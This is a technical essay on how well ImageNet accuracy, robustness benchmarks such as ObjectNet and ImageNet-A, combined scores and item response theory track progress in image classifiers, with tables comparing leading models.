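| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average BioBench score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9% | 43.5 |
| SigLIP | 87.8% | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7% | 41.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7% | 36.9 |
| CLIP | 83.9% | 36.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0% | 41.7 |
| BioCLIP | 58.5% | 34.3 |

The first five are general-purpose models, and they rank in the same order on ImageNet and BioBench, except that DINOv2 and AIMv2 tie on ImageNet. The last two specialise in biology and do far better on BioBench than their ImageNet accuracy suggests. ImageNet is therefore a worse guide when the candidates include specialised models. But specialisation cannot explain why DINOv2 beats AIMv2 by almost 5 points on BioBench, and seven models are too few to explain the results of all 46.

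Some of the tasks also separate the models poorly. On the plankton images, every family's best model scored between 2.1 and 4.2, and guessing would score 2.1. The wildlife-camera task separates the models better. DINOv2 scored 30.5 on it and AIMv2 scored 20.5, although the two have equal ImageNet accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found a pattern in a medical task similar to that in the practical datasets. They trained their largest network to classify tissue from bowel tumours using ten examples per class. Its error was 25.2% after pre-training on 1 billion web pictures and 25.9% after 100 billion, while its zero-shot ImageNet error fell from 29.6% to 24.9%. On bird species, error fell from 41.6% to 36.3%, so more web data helped with some specialised subjects but not with tumour tissue.

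### Do robustness scores predict transfer better?

BioBench and the study of practical datasets show that clean accuracy can be a weak guide to performance on new tasks, but neither compares it with scores on the harder ImageNet tests. Djolonga and colleagues made that comparison, separately from their scaling experiments. They calculated 23 robustness scores for each of 39 models, then fine-tuned the models on 19 new tasks with 1,000 labelled examples per task. The three groups of tasks use ordinary photographs, specialised images from medicine and satellites, and mostly synthetic scenes that test how well a model estimates position and distance.

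Models' average robustness scores had a correlation of 0.73 with their average transfer scores, but ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer at least as well. When the researchers subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its average robustness score, the correlation with transfer fell to 0.12.

If harder tests measured a general ability that clean accuracy doesn't measure, models with unusually high robustness for their clean accuracy should also learn new tasks unusually well. The correlation of 0.12 is evidence against a strong link, but it is imprecise. If the 39 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.4. Because they came in 12 groups of related models, the real uncertainty is larger.

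The subtraction is also cruder than effective robustness, with its fitted line. Suppose that average robustness $R$ rises by $b$ points for each point of clean accuracy $A$, and that $\rho$ is a model's distance from the line $R=bA+c$. The remainder is then

$$R-A=(b-1)A+c+\rho.$$

Unless $b$ is exactly 1, clean accuracy still affects the remainder, so a fitted baseline might give a correlation higher or lower than 0.12. The description of the robustness scores also lists ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and the video sets but not ImageNet-A, so the result is weaker evidence about adversarially selected tests.

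The harder tests predict transfer no better when tasks are split into separate groups. No robustness score predicted transfer well for specialised images or synthetic scenes, and ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor for synthetic scenes. Some models also transferred worse than both their ImageNet and robustness scores would predict. Djolonga and colleagues attribute some of these cases to batch normalisation, a common method of keeping signals inside a network at a steady scale, which they say works less well for transfer than an alternative.

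Fine-tuning may hide the value of robustness. In these experiments, a model that has never seen a satellite image is trained on 1,000 labelled ones, so its robustness to unfamiliar images matters less. CLIP's large advantage on drawings and unusual photographs is still useful to people who use it without retraining, even if it does not help CLIP learn to read medical scans any faster.

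## Which benchmarks best track progress?

The case for the harder tests, which Hendrycks and Dietterich sketched in 2019, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clean accuracy has little room left to rise, so it no longer separates the leading models.
2. Models that differ in quality still get different scores on shifted tests.
3. The images that people use classifiers on differ from ImageNet's.
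4. Therefore, shifted tests measure progress better than clean accuracy does.

Five leading models from 2022 to 2025 (ViT-G, ViT-22B, SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3) all score between 88.4% and 89.5% on ImageNet. Relabelling studies disagree on whether the best classifiers' true error rate is 2% or 9%. If it is 9%, the ImageNet images can still measure progress, but only with better labels.

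The same five models range from 69.6% to 80.2% on ObjectNet, so some shifted tests still separate them. It is less certain that the gaps reflect quality, because a model can also gain on a shifted test if it receives larger images, if the alterations to its training images resemble the test, or if it differs from the reference model.

Users' images do differ from ImageNet's, but the conclusion also assumes that a lead on these shifted tests predicts a lead on users' images. A wildlife camera, for example, produces night shots and half-hidden animals rather than the origami or noisy studio photographs in these tests. The evidence for this assumption is weak, since Djolonga and colleagues found that robustness scores hardly helped predict success on new tasks once they had accounted for clean accuracy.

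"Progress" also has two meanings. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs to know which is better, while a hospital needs to know how often a model will be wrong on the hospital's scans. A benchmark can rank methods correctly and still be useless for estimating that error rate. For example, Perception Encoder's error is about 11% on ImageNet and ImageNet-A and 20% on ObjectNet, but the hospital can't use any of these figures to predict the model's error on its scans.

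### From a score to a claim about progress

Psychologists have long had to justify the conclusions they draw from test scores, such as judging a person's suitability for a job from an intelligence test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025, revised 2026), by the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, adapts their methods to machine learning. Its basic idea is that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, which researchers should state and check one at a time. If the evidence for an assumption is poor, they should narrow the conclusion.

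Getting from an ImageNet score to a claim about image classification takes three steps:

| Step | What it infers | What must hold | Evidence for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Performance on unseen images of the same kind | The test images are independent of the model, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough | Good, though researchers have reused the same images for years |
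| Extrapolation | Performance on other benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others | Weak for accuracy figures, good for rankings |
| Conceptualisation | Performance on the task itself | The problem describes the task, the pictures represent the classes, and the scoring rule reflects success | Plausible within limits |

The scoring rule is one of those limits. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a model whose five guesses for a picture are "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". If the label is "miniature schnauzer", top-5 accuracy gives the model full credit. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier gets no credit, even if the picture shows a dog in a street. Top-1 accuracy avoids the first fault but makes the second worse, because a model gets only one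 chance to match the label.

It takes less evidence to justify a benchmark's ranking of models than its accuracy figures. If every model loses 12 points on new photographs, the old scores overestimated accuracy on those photographs but still ranked the models correctly. This is roughly what happened on ImageNetV2. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can justifiably be used to track engineering progress, but not to predict absolute error rates elsewhere.

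This weakens the argument for shifted tests. Large drops in accuracy under a shift show that clean accuracy overstates reliability, but not that it ranks methods wrongly. If methods rank in the same order on clean and shifted tests, the shifted test adds little to a comparison of them, however low its scores are.

ImageNet accuracy best predicts how models rank on other tests when their accuracies differ widely, as those of AlexNet and ConvNeXt do. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy often rank in a different order on tests such as ImageNet-R. The evidence for stable rankings therefore supports using ImageNet accuracy to track progress over the past decade, but not to choose among today's best models.

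Tests on shifted images have to pass the same three steps. ImageNet-A fails the independence condition for ResNet-50, the model used to select its images. LAION-C meets that condition better, but so far there is little evidence that its model rankings hold on anything except other corruption tests.

### How much does each test add to clean accuracy?

A second test is useful only if it adds information beyond clean accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues measured this with the 39 models from their transfer study, which fall into 12 groups by training method and data. They trained a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) to predict a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy alone. They then added one or two of the 23 robustness scores and recorded how much the predictions improved.

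Most benchmark scores improved the predictions very little. The most helpful scores came from newly collected images or video rather than altered ImageNet pictures. ObjectNet and YouTube-BB were the best pair, although the difference between them and some other pairs was within the margin of error.

In a second analysis, Djolonga and colleagues examined how many separate qualities the tests measure. They predicted the models' scores on each test from clean accuracy, then looked for patterns that several tests shared in the differences between actual and predicted scores. Only one pattern was stronger than expected by chance, so in this group of models the tests measured about one thing besides clean accuracy.

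With about three models per group, the guesses are unstable, and weaker patterns could easily go unnoticed. A test could also distinguish groups without measuring how good the models are. ObjectNet, for example, is sensitive to image size, so its scores might reflect the image size each group's developers prefer. The models date from 2020 or earlier and don't include CLIP. Explaining newer models' scores also seems to require more than one extra quality. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 12 points on ObjectNet but has more errors on ImageNet-C, which a single quality that raises every shifted score can't explain.

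Some of the information that clean accuracy misses may still be available from clean images. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compared the probabilities that a model assigns to pairs of ImageNet validation pictures. They used 2,000 pairs from the same class and 2,000 from different classes. If $D_{\text{same}}$ and $D_{\text{diff}}$ are the average squared distances between the two sets of probabilities, the score is

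$$\mathrm{STAMP}=1-\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{diff}}}.$$

On one measure, a model scores near 1 if it responds almost identically to all pictures of a class. Among 27 ImageNet models, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.98 on ObjectNet and at least 0.90 on DollarStreet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. With clean accuracy held constant, the correlation was still about 0.66 for ImageNet-C and about 0.94 for ObjectNet.

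Any information STAMP adds to clean accuracy must come mostly from how a model divides its probability among the classes, which top-1 accuracy ignores. To see why, suppose a model always puts all its probability on one class, is right with probability $a$, and scatters its wrong answers over many classes. Two pictures of the same class then get the same output only if the model is right about both, which happens with probability $a^2$. Pictures from different classes almost never get the same output, so STAMP is about $a^2$ and adds no information beyond clean accuracy.

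STAMP is promising as a quick first check because it takes about 12 seconds per model. But Mahbub and Biswas's results don't show that it can rank the leading models. Their 27 models ranged from small ResNets to large transformers, which made them easy to rank, and they excluded self-supervised models whose classifiers did not work.

### Six criteria

The evidence so far suggests six questions to ask about a benchmark:

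- Is there room left between the best score and the highest score that the labels allow?
- Are the gaps between leading models large compared with the margin of error?
- Did the researchers choose the images without using one model's mistakes?
- Do the test images differ from what the models trained on?
- Are the labels correct?
- Do results on the test predict results on other images and tasks?

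The table compares the standard deviation of the five leading models' scores with the 95% margin of sampling error for one score.

| Test | Range of the five scores | Standard deviation | Margin of error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.4–89.5% | 0.42 points | 0.27 points | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 91.1–94.3% | 1.2 points | 0.30 points | 4.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 78.8–89.0% | 3.8 points | 0.82 points | 4.7 |
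| ObjectNet | 69.6–80.2% | 4.4 points | 0.61 points | 7.2 |

ObjectNet separates the five models best, even though it has fewer usable images than ImageNet (18,574 versus 50,000). A high ratio only shows that the gaps between models are not sampling noise. Part of ObjectNet's spread could still come from image size and small differences in how the developers ran the tests.

The next table applies all six criteria. The years shown are those of the evidence. A new generation of models could quickly change the answers on room and separation.

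| Test | Room left | Separates leading models | No reference model | Far from training data | Labels | Predicts results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Little (2025) | Barely (2025) | Yes (2014) | No (2014) | About 12% wrong (2026) | Well across a wide range (2018), weakly among strong models (2023, 2025) |
| ReaL labels | Little (2020) | Weakly (2020) | Mostly; six models proposed labels (2020) | No (2020) | Better, but some valid labels missing (2020) | Little evidence (2020) |
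| ImageNetV2 | Some (2025) | Little better than clean accuracy (2025) | Yes (2019) | No; built to resemble ImageNet (2019) | At least 4% wrong (2026) | Mostly repeats the clean ranking (2019) |
| ImageNet-C | Some (2025) | Yes with 1,000 classes, little with 16 (2025) | Yes (2019) | Not for web-trained models (2025) | Same as clean (2026) | New corruptions, but less reliably for gains from augmentation (2021, 2026) |
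| LAION-C | Much; best 67.5% (2025) | Yes (2025) | Mostly; a transformer helped set the difficulty (2025) | Further than ImageNet-C (2025) | Hand-checked, in 16 broad classes (2025) | Partly agrees with ImageNet-C (2025) |
| ImageNet-A | Little; best 89.0% (2025) | Yes, but selection widens the gaps (2025) | No (2019) | Few near-copies (2023) | About 6–10% wrong (2026) | Little evidence (2023) |
| ObjectNet | Some; best 80.2% (2025) | Yes (2025) | Yes (2019) | Few near-copies (2023) | At least 2% wrong (2026) | Adds to clean accuracy (2020), but little evidence on other tasks |
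| ImageNet-R | Little; best 94.3% (2023) | Somewhat (2025) | Yes (2020) | No; web data include many drawings (2024) | At least 1.5% wrong (2026) | Rose much faster than DollarStreet (2024) |
| DollarStreet and GeoDE | Much on DollarStreet, little on GeoDE (2025) | Little evidence (2025) | Yes (2023) | Partly; many homes unlike those in web pictures (2024) | Poor fit to ImageNet's classes on DollarStreet, better on GeoDE (2024) | Measure regional gaps directly (2024) |

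ObjectNet is the best overall benchmark for comparing leading general-purpose models. Its main weakness is that it partly measures how well a model recognizes small objects in cluttered photographs, as Borji's experiment with boxed objects showed. LAION-C leaves more room for improvement, and its scores vary more between models, but its distortions are unlike anything most users will encounter.

The criteria also conflict. Li and colleagues had to make LAION-C less realistic to keep it far from web training data. No strong evidence shows that any test in the table predicts results on unrelated tasks better than clean accuracy does, and this is the most important gap for a measure of progress.

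### Averages and other combined scores

Since every test has some weakness, an obvious response is to combine several, but the result depends heavily on the method. The table combines the five models' scores on clean images, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet in three ways. The last column averages the four scores after converting each to the number of standard deviations above or below the five models' mean on that test.

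| Model | Average score | Average rank | Average in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 87.7% (1st) | 1.6 (1st) | +0.6 (1st) |
| DINOv3 | 86.4% (2nd) | 3.5 (4th) | −0.3 (4th) |
| SigLIP 2 | 86.1% (3rd) | 2.9 (3rd) | +0.1 (3rd) |
| ViT-22B | 85.5% (4th) | 2.5 (2nd) | +0.5 (2nd) |
| ViT-G | 82.3% (5th) | 4.5 (5th) | −0.9 (5th) |

DINOv3 and ViT-22B swap second and fourth place depending on how the four test scores are combined. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a plain average gives more influence to tests with more headroom. This favors DINOv3, which does well on the two tests whose scores vary most. Using ranks or standard deviations gives all four tests equal influence, but this gives full weight to the tiny differences in clean accuracy, which are not much larger than the sampling error.

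Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a combined score from nine qualities of 326 models. Besides clean accuracy, it covers robustness to computed attacks, to corruptions and to changes of style. It also covers how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy (calibration), how evenly it treats the classes, how much it relies on the object and its shape, and how many parameters it has. For a model with value $s_i$ on quality $i$, the score is

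$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 326 models, leaving out the top and bottom 10%, and $w_i$ is a weight that users can change. The three kinds of robustness share one unit of weight by default. For calibration error and the number of parameters, where lower is better, the sign is reversed.

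Hesse and colleagues rejected average ranks because they don't show how large the gaps between models are, and they change whenever someone adds a model to the comparison. Fixed means and standard deviations avoid both problems. When the team recalculated them from random samples of 100 models, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

The score can be stable without measuring robustness. CLIP's large ViT-L/14 version and ResNet-50 both have 76% clean accuracy, and CLIP does better on all three kinds of robustness, on class balance and on both measures of what it relies on. CLIP does worse only on size and calibration, with 427 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25 million and about five times the calibration error, but that is enough to place it 243rd of 326, behind ResNet-50 at 214th. The ranking is therefore a poor summary of progress in recognising unusual images, though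 it may be sensible for someone who needs a small model with trustworthy confidence values.

Effective robustness also combines clean and shifted accuracy. It helps explain a gain but is a poor target by itself because it can fall while shifted accuracy rises, as happened with CLIP on ImageNetV2 after training on ImageNet.

### Does it help to add more kinds of test?

Two recent results on combining tests seem to disagree. The first concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

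A simple formula reproduces this effect. Let $V$ be the variance of the general differences between models, $W$ the variance of advantages that a model has on one benchmark only, and $E$ the error from using a limited total number of tasks. With $B$ benchmarks,

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V}{V+W/B+E}.$$

The two published figures fit if $W$ is about 1.06 times $V$ and $E$ is about 0.22 times $V$. Adding tasks from a single benchmark reduces $E$ but not $W$, so even an unlimited number of them would raise reliability only to 0.49. The figures for image classifiers will differ, but by the same reasoning, adding a sixteenth corruption to ImageNet-C probably helps less than adding photographs from a new source.

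*Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) reports an opposing result. Across 18 benchmarks that combine several tasks, the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking was to irrelevant changes.

The two findings are compatible. A wide range of tests gives a better estimate of a model's general ability if that ability explains much of the variation in scores. When tests disagree strongly, general ability explains less, and which model ranks first depends on the choice and weighting of tests. For example, DINOv3's rank among the five models above depends on the averaging method. In such cases, separate scores are more informative than a total.

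An average over the images *within* a test can also hide disagreement. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a paper from December 2025, describes a method that searches shifted test sets for groups of related examples on which the usual link between clean and shifted accuracy does not hold. The method found such groups in several widely used benchmarks. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article about the study, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital had high average performance at another but were the worst models on up to 75% of the patients there.

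Anyone who searches a large test set for examples on which better models do worse will find some. Groups of such examples are stronger evidence when the examples share a recognisable feature, as the paper reports they do, and when models not used in the search also fail on them. For a hospital, even a small group of this kind may matter more than the average score.

### Estimating one ability from many tests

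Item response theory, a method from educational testing, combines tests without averaging their percentages. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test taker together. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which applies it to language models, gives the simplest version. A model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

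This is almost the same as Recht and colleagues' difficulty-and-skill model. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a version that also gives each question a discrimination $a$ and replaces $\theta-b$ with $a(\theta-b)$. Take two images of difficulty 0.5, the first with $a=2$ and the second with $a=0.5$. If a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, its chance of a correct answer rises from 27% to 73% on the first image but only from 44% to 56% on the second. The second image is therefore much less useful for telling a weaker model from a stronger one.

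For image classifiers, this approach would give little weight to mislabelled pictures, which usually have low or even negative discrimination because better models are no more likely than weaker ones to give the wrong label. It would also put an old test and a new one on the same scale, provided some models have been tested on both. Researchers could then keep measuring ability after ImageNet-A is saturated, without assuming that 80% means the same on every test.

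The method can also shorten tests. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) used it to look for a subset of OpenML-CC18, a standard collection of classification datasets, that would work as well as the full collection.

The main objection is that summarising a model with one number assumes a single underlying ability, which the scores of SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 already contradict. If most models in the sample learned from ImageNet alone, images that only CLIP recognises could look like bad questions, and the method would give less weight to the images on which CLIP is better. Estimates of ability and difficulty can also be inaccurate, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* warns, and they often assume that abilities follow a normal distribution.

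Multidimensional versions estimate several abilities for each model. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* describes one that separates visual ability, textual ability and the ability to combine the two. A similar statistical model for image classifiers might separate clean recognition, resistance to corruption and recognition of unfamiliar styles. It would need results from many varied classifiers to estimate these abilities reliably.

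*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of 16 AI agents on 5,896 tasks, found that a single combined score accounted for 67.1% of the variation between agents across whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of this drop is expected because single-task results are much noisier than averages over many tasks. The rest suggests that the agents have strengths and weaknesses that benchmark averages hide.

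### Tests that change over time

Regularly renewing a test is another way to address saturation and the overlap between test images and training data. *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2024) proposes pools of test images that keep growing, so developers cannot tune their models to a fixed set. Its two benchmarks, Lifelong-ImageNet and Lifelong-CIFAR10, are large but do not yet grow.

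Changing the pictures each year makes scores from different years hard to compare. Every model scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, so models could seem to get worse on a yearly test when only the pictures had changed. The organisers would need to retest a fixed group of older models every year. They could then report how far a new model is ahead of that group, or use item response theory to put scores from different years on one scale.

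When adversarial selection is repeated in rounds, people collect examples on which the current model fails, developers train a better model on them, and the cycle begins again. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2023) proved that progress in a simple version of this design can stall after only three rounds. Wrong or disputed labels lead to even worse results. A more complicated design, which arranges the rounds in a hierarchy, guarantees strictly more progress. Simulations on two popular datasets supported the theory.

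That result is about using the rounds to improve models, so it doesn't rule out a new test set each year that nobody trains on. For measuring progress, a fresh random sample is safer than a set of images that one model got wrong, because it doesn't favor any model and the average error on it still estimates how often models fail on the kind of images sampled.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

Clean ImageNet accuracy is still the best single record of long-term progress in image classification, because almost every model has a score and architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Corrected labels make comparisons among the highest-scoring models more meaningful.

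For leading general-purpose models, ObjectNet is the best of the established tests, but it should be used with ImageNet-C because the two can give different results. All models should receive images of the same size, prepared in the same way. ImageNet-A can still be informative when none of the models resembles ResNet-50.

Researchers testing a new training method should report clean accuracy, effective and relative robustness, and results on corruptions that were not used to develop the method. ImageNet-C-bar is a suitable source of these corruptions for models trained on ImageNet, and LAION-C for models trained on web images.

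A new adversarially selected set works well for finding weaknesses because it collects hundreds of failures for researchers to study. Researchers should not use it to rank the model whose mistakes went into it. GeoDE and DollarStreet, scored separately for each region, are the right choice for a product meant for households around the world.

A clinic, farm or factory needs to test a model on labelled pictures from its own cameras, including poor-quality ones, because none of these public tests can measure the model's error rate there. Even a good score on those pictures isn't enough to decide whether to use the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the rule for acting on the model's answers must also reflect the real benefits and drawbacks, treat different groups fairly and cause no wider harm. Missing a melanoma is far worse than sending a healthy patient for a second look, but accuracy counts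 each as one error.
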